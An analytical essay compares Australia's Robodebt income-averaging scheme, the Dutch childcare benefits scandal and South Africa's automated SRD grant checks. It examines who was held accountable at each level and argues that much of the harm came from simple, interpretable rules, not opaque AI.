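She appears to owe A$5,850 over 13 fortnights, although she owes nothing. Her annual income and the arithmetic are correct, but the error comes from assuming that she earned the same amount every fortnight. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that this assumption is unlikely to hold for people who don't work standard full-time hours, particularly students, whose academic year does not match the tax year.

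Australia's Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* puts the number affected at about 450,000. Some fell deep into debt or went without food, and some died by suicide.

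Staff could not have checked most of these debts. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* reports that the government expected 867,000 "interventions" over three years, or about 289,000 a year. The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, could manually investigate fewer than 30,000 cases a year, or about one in ten, and people had to disprove the other debts themselves.

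### The warnings about Robodebt

Before the scheme began, the government had good reason to know that averaging was unlawful. In 2014, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had advice that averaging would require a change in the law. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, told Social Services in 2015 that the revised plan would use averaging only as a last resort, after manual investigation. He knew his department did not have the staff for those investigations.

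Others objected once the scheme was running. Professor Peter Whiteford, whose analysis ANU Reporter describes, warned about averaging in 2017. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal rejected averaging in numerous first-level decisions, yet the scheme continued. These decisions helped only the individuals concerned and did not change the rule for anyone else.

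The Ombudsman could have challenged the rule itself. But Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, did not hand over the 2014 advice and gave the misleading impression that it concerned a different proposal. The Ombudsman had the powers a forum needs under Bovens's definition of accountability, but no reliable way to tell that the account was false.

The government conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced all the averaged debts to zero, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024). Prime Minister Scott Morrison, who had been social services minister when the scheme began, apologised that June.

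### What happened to the people behind Robodebt

A royal commission into Robodebt, an independent inquiry that can compel evidence, reported in July 2023. It obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Albanese's statement the day the commission reported, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quoted its conclusion that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission's report (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023) also examines why government lawyers, the tribunal, the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner had not stopped the scheme.

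A separate taskforce found that 12 current and former public servants had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times, as SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds* reports. Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services, was responsible for 12 of the breaches, which included failing to ensure that anyone sought legal advice and creating a culture in which staff could not properly raise problems. In Sattlegger and colleagues' terms, she had failed in her meta-task responsibility to give others the conditions to act well.

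The royal commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which published its findings on 11 March 2026. According to the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, Withnell and Wilson engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading others, and the other four, including Campbell and Morrison, did not act corruptly. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) said the NACC's findings cleared him of the royal commission's allegation that he had misled Cabinet.

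Officials cleared of corruption may still have failed to meet their responsibilities. The NACC found that Campbell was not corrupt, but she had still broken the code 12 times. A minister can also fail to ask an obvious question without being dishonest, and the NACC's task was not to judge how well ministers had supervised the scheme.

Nobody is likely to face prosecution. The NACC concluded that the admissible evidence could not prove an offence by Withnell or Wilson beyond reasonable doubt, because the law bars prosecutors from using key admissions the two made to the NACC. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that witnesses must answer the investigators' questions, and in exchange prosecutors may not use the answers against them. The public learned far more about Robodebt as a result, but the sanction was weaker. In March 2026 the government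 said it would also publish the sealed chapter in which the royal commission had made its referrals (Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek, in *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*).

Victims have had to wait longer. On 23 June 2026, the Federal Court approved A$475 million in compensation, on top of about A$112 million from an earlier settlement. The new money averages A$3,800 for each of the roughly 125,000 registered claimants. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the lawyers expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, but people who chose an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began. SBS reports that the total cost to the government is more than A$2.4 billion, well above the value of the debts it had raised.

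Suppliers had a peripheral role. Human Services hired the consultancy PwC in early 2017 to help with operational problems, and private debt collectors pursued some of the money. None of the six people the NACC investigated worked for PwC or the debt collectors.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and worked out the final amount later. Parents had to pay part of the cost themselves. For years, if a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share, the authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit. It also stopped payments to groups of parents because it suspected their childcare agency of fraud. It classed many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which denied them an affordable repayment plan. Tens of thousands of parents suffered, many of them with debts they had no prospect of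 repaying.

The tax authority also had a risk model, which learned from past cases and scored applications so that officials could review the riskiest. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model's inputs included whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen, and that the reviewing officials got no explanation of a high score. They could ask a parent for receipts, but they did not know why her application had scored high.

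Kastanas and Pavlidis (2025), in *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act*, write that risk-scoring algorithms "falsely labelled thousands of families as fraudsters". That wording puts too much of the blame on the model. Later they describe the problem better, as severe sanctions imposed for minor discrepancies without adequate individual assessment.

Suppose a mother has received €10,000 and cannot prove that she paid €300 of her share, so the authority reclaims the full €10,000. The model may explain why an official opened her file and not her neighbour's, but it does not explain the size of the bill. She would have received the same bill if an official had picked her file at random. If the authority had reclaimed only what she could not account for, she would have owed a few hundred euros at most, even if the model had picked her file.

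The model itself caused harm by exposing people without Dutch citizenship to more checks, and every check was dangerous under the all-or-nothing rule. But officials, not the model, chose which childcare agencies to investigate. Measuring the model's share of the damage would require finding out how many of the ruined parents it had selected and what would have happened to them under a milder rule.

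The Council of State, the country's highest court for such cases, had accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the statute for years. In October 2019, it ruled that the same legislation allowed the authority to reclaim a proportionate amount. Officials and judges had therefore enforced a harsh rule that the law did not require, and a better risk model would not have changed that.

Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of the parents, was among the first to raise the alarm. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the authority and called for compensation. A lawyer at the authority gave similar advice that year, but her superiors did not follow it. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions, and journalists published what the authority had not told parliament.

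In December 2020 a parliamentary committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), blamed ministers, officials, parliament itself and the administrative courts. The government resigned in January 2021, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte returned to office after the next election. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The data protection authority, AP, fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its use of nationality data, but the fine only transferred public money within the state.

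The resignation was a more dramatic act of political accountability than anything in Australia, but the parents learned less from it about who had done what. Sattlegger and colleagues could also assign several of the duties only to whole departments. Australia named individuals but largely shielded its ministers from accountability.

### South Africa's automated grant checks

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults without the means to support themselves. It is now worth R370 a month and is limited to people with incomes of no more than R624 a month. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) automatically checks applicants against government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. It also asks banks how much money has entered applicants' accounts. May (2026), in *A peak behind South Africa's digitalised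 grants system*, found that the government has contracts with commercial banks to do the checking.

The bank check counts any deposit, whatever it was for. Suppose a woman with no job receives R700 from her brother to pay for their mother's medicine. The deposit exceeds R624, so she loses the grant for that month. Under the rules before the court, she could appeal online but could not submit evidence she had left out of her original application, and no official could listen to her explanation at any stage.

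Two organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice (IEJ) and #PayTheGrants, took the government to court with affidavits from 79 applicants, according to the IEJ. On 23 January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled largely in their favour. Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, gave several reasons:

- Many of the people who need the grant have no smartphone or internet access, so the government could not justify accepting only online applications.
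- Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable. The government had told applicants to keep their entries up to date, which the judge called absurd because the databases belong to the government.
- "Income" in the regulations means money that a person receives regularly from work, business or investments. The bank check also counted one-off gifts and money that someone was holding for others.
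- The government conceded that the appeal process was too narrow.
- The state used the checks to keep the number of recipients down and save money. It estimated that 18.3 million people had incomes below the threshold but budgeted for only 10.5 million.

The judge accepted that a programme on this scale needs safeguards against fraud, and he upheld the questions on the form about where applicants get their money. He objected to safeguards that screened out people entitled to the grant. According to one estimate before the court, the checks wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, partly because they used unemployment data more than a year old.

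Nobody knows exactly how much of the exclusion came from automation. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) links the new digital process to a drop in recipients from 16 million to 5.6 million. But the April 2022 regulations that made applications online-only also lowered the income limit to R350, which would have excluded many people even if officials had reviewed every application themselves. After another lawsuit, the government raised the limit to R624.

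The judgment also shows how an institution can avoid explaining itself in open court. Social Development and SASSA ran the grant, but they left most of the argument to the Treasury, and the judge wrote that they had "totally abdicated their responsibilities" in the case. He added that the finance minister's power to agree to spending does not include dictating rules that keep applicants out.

### The appeal

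The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The government's lawyers warned that the changes could cost up to R139 billion a year. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that counsel for SASSA said the system had about 15 million people on it and that replacing the automated process with humans would cause "administrative paralysis". He admitted that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people but said those people could appeal. Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports the reply that the databases had a 33% error rate and that 99% of appeals failed.

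The warning about paralysis is right if human control means reviewing every person's case each month. Spending five minutes a month on each of 15 million people would take officials 1.25 million hours a month, the work of more than 8,000 full-time staff. Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa argue in *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* (2026) that the system cannot take account of informal livelihoods without human review. But an agency could limit that review to people who dispute a refusal, and let them bring evidence.

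The High Court's order is also vulnerable because it struck down the regulations that allowed the bank and database checks, which would leave SASSA with little more than the grant applicant's own declaration and the questionnaire. The applicants in the case had suggested a milder alternative, in which SASSA would report on how to fix the bank check and ignore its results until the court was satisfied. That would have kept open the possibility of a working check and given the court a reason to look at the system again.

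On 25 November 2026 the appeal court had still not ruled. About 8 million people were receiving the grant, and the government said it could not finalise a permanent replacement until the court ruled (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). The government has extended the grant to March 2028. No minister, manager or bank has faced a personal sanction in the case. The IEJ and #PayTheGrants brought it against SASSA and the minister of social development, and the finance minister joined later.

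### Harm without a black box

Much of this harm came from rules that were easy to understand. Robodebt divided a year's income by the number of fortnights. SASSA's bank check compares deposits with R624, and the Dutch authority reclaimed the full amount if anything was missing. Of these tools, only the Dutch risk model was hard to understand, and it did not set the size of the debts.

This seriously weakens arguments that people lose control of government decisions mainly because AI is opaque. Busuioc recommends interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, and averaging is about as interpretable as a model can be. Officials who fully understood it still used it. The public and the Ombudsman could not see the legal advice or the staffing figures, and no technique for explaining software would have revealed either.

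Simplicity did help the critics, however. Whiteford could identify the mistake in 2017 because he knew what averaging does to irregular earnings. Twala could compare the bank check with the legal meaning of "income" in a few paragraphs, whereas the court in the SyRI case could not examine the risk model at all. If Robodebt had used a neural network that produced equally false debts, people would probably have needed longer to prove the debts were false, because opacity makes a bad decision harder to challenge even when something else caused it.

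Better software might have prevented some of the harm. A language model that read a bank statement alongside the applicant's explanation could often tell a gift from a wage, which the bank check cannot. But if the judge was right that the checks served to save money, SASSA had no incentive to buy software that would approve more people.

### Who answered at each level

| Level | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | South African grant |
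|---|---|---|---|
| Law and policy | Morrison apologised; the NACC cleared him of corruption | The government resigned | Ministers are defending the regulations on appeal |
| Design and purchase | The NACC found that Withnell had acted corruptly | AP fined the tax authority | The High Court struck down the checks; the banks were not parties |
| Organisation | Twelve public servants had breached the code | The committee criticised the authority; no criminal investigation | The judge criticised the department and SASSA |
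| Individual case | Staff could investigate about one case in ten | Officials did not know why the model had flagged a file | No official considered the applicant's explanation |
| Review and redress | The tribunal cleared single debts; Wilson misled the Ombudsman | Judges upheld the harsh rule until 2019 | Appellants could not submit new evidence |

In Australia and the Netherlands, the consequences fell mostly on people at the top three levels, including Campbell, who had run a department, and the ministers who had governed the Netherlands. This does not fit Elish's account of the moral crumple zone, in which the nearest operator takes the blame. But claimants, who had less control over the systems than any operator, had suffered from the errors for years before anyone senior answered for them.

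Robodebt gives some support to the sceptics who doubt that technology creates responsibility gaps. Investigators with enough power found people who had known about the problem and misled others, although it had looked like a system failure. The Dutch case fits the sceptics' view less well. Judges deferred to the authority, the authority relied on the judges, and parliament had demanded toughness on fraud, so each could point to someone else who had approved the rule.

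All three countries had accountability forums throughout, but accountability came late because the forums lacked information or powers they needed. The Ombudsman did not have a truthful account, the Australian tribunal could not end the rule for everyone, and the South African appeal tribunal could not consider new evidence. Transparency was most useful when it revealed a purpose or a piece of advice, such as the budget for 10.5 million people.

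These cases mostly support Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition. An auditor could have tested Robodebt by spreading the same annual earnings differently across fortnights. The correct benefit would have changed, but the averaged figure would have stayed the same. However, the systems did respond to other human reasons, since they saved money as budget officials wanted. The condition therefore identifies the fault only if the statute's reasons take priority over the agency's.

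The lawyers who want officials to be free to decide can point to the South African woman with the R700 deposit, whose problem a person with authority could solve in a minute. The Dutch case fits their argument less well. Human officials reviewed files and human judges reviewed the officials' decisions, but for years both applied the all-or-nothing rule, although the statute gave them more freedom than they believed.

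The view that institutions must answer correctly identifies who held power in all three cases, but Robodebt counts against its main remedy. Green wants elected bodies to approve a system before an agency uses it. The Australian Cabinet did approve Robodebt, but it relied on a submission shaped by Withnell's false assurances. The NACC thought that competent, independent legal advice would very likely have stopped the scheme in that form. Prior approval therefore needs someone outside the agency who can check what the agency tells the people deciding.

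The South African figures are the most uncomfortable for defenders of automation. The applicants say that a third of the database results were wrong, but a tribunal that may not consider new evidence would have had little chance of detecting such errors. Coglianese and Lehr's suggested limit of 5% errors is based on reversal rates, so a system in which 99% of appeals fail would easily meet it.
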